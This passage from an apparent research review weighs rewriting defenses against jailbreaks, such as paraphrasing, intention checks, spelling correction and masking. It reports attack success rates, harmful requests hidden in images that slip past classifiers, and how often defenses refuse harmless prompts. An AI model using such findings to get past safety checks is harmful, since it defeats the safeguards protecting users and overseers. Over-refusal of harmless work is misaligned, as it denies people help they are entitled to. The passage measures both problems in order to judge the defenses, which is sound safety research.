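| Harmful answers to plain requests | 2.51% | 8.00% | 6.50% | 0.50% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 8.0% | 10.0% | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| Response quality on harmless prompts | 67.9% | 56.8% | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Seconds per prompt | 13.6 | 59.3 | 41.5 | 15.7 |

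Paraphrasing plain harmful requests raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 2.51% to 6.50%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 3.67% to 10.44%. These rates should not have risen if paraphrasing made harmful requests easier to recognize. Paraphrasing also made Llama refuse a third of the harmless prompts and nearly halved the quality of its answers. Much of paraphrasing's success against jailbreaks may therefore come from losing or garbling the request.

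Intention analysis, which has the model identify a prompt's purpose before answering, fits the reply better. It reduced harmful answers to both jailbreaks and plain requests and kept most of the response quality, but the model also refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

*DoubtProbe* (2026) tested a defense of this kind on Qwen2.5-72B by checking the intent of each prompt. The check lowered the success rate of automatically optimized attacks from 26.3% to 3.3%, but that of manual and conversational jailbreaks only from 21.4% to 18.7%. A pretext that misleads the model when it answers can probably also mislead it when it checks the intent. The defense also raised the share of harmless prompts wrongly refused from 0.1% to 3.5%.

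Rewriting can hide a harmful request from a safety classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested a classifier on harmful requests that attackers had placed inside images. It blocked 92% of them when given an exact transcript, 69% when a model had restated the request in plain words, and 42% when a model had paraphrased the transcript. The paraphrases contained only a quarter of the important words in the original requests.

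The same researchers tested SemanticSmooth on a model that reads images as well as text. With a larger perturbation budget, the average attack succeeded 22.0% of the time, but at least one of the eleven attacks worked for 83% of the harmful requests. An attacker who can try several methods therefore succeeds much more often than the average attack does. These attacks disguised requests in unusual formats, so they are a different test from ordinary role-play.

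Rewriting probably does make a model's refusal training effective against some requests, and Granite's results may be an example. But the evidence doesn't support relying on it, because the rewrites that protect most also tend to discard content or lead to refusals of many harmless prompts.

### Text that must stay exact

A paraphrase can keep a prompt's general meaning and still make it impossible to answer correctly. One harmless prompt that Ji and colleagues tested asked for a film review in English, using only lowercase letters. A summary of the prompt kept the lowercase requirement but dropped the one for English. Changing the prompt's verbs to the past tense turned "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request.

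Spelling correction can damage text that contained no errors. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to put the pan on the tray. If the corrector's dictionary contains "pen" but not "pan", the robot receives an instruction to move a pen. Unusual surnames, product names and variable names in computer code are at similar risk. Someone who asks for proofreading may receive no corrections, because the defense has already removed the mistakes.

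Numbers are a problem for methods that guess missing text. If an answer depends on three figures that each take up one token, masking 30% of the tokens leaves all three visible in only about 34% of copies. The model cannot recover a masked figure unless the prompt repeats it. Quotations are also a problem when the exact words matter. For example, a user might ask who wrote a line, and the defense might replace its verbs with synonyms.

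A defense could leave code, quotations and numbers untouched, but any attack in those parts of the prompt would also remain. It could instead use the rewritten prompt only for a safety check and let the model answer the original. Zhang and colleagues built such a system, which restates a request in plain words for a safety classifier. It preserves exact strings, but its protection was limited. With the best classifier, at least one of the eleven attacks still worked for 68% of harmful requests on their main test model, compared with 89% with no defense. The figure was 66% for the best classifier without the restating step. The system also refused 33% to 62% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, depending on the classifier, while the undefended model refused about 26%.
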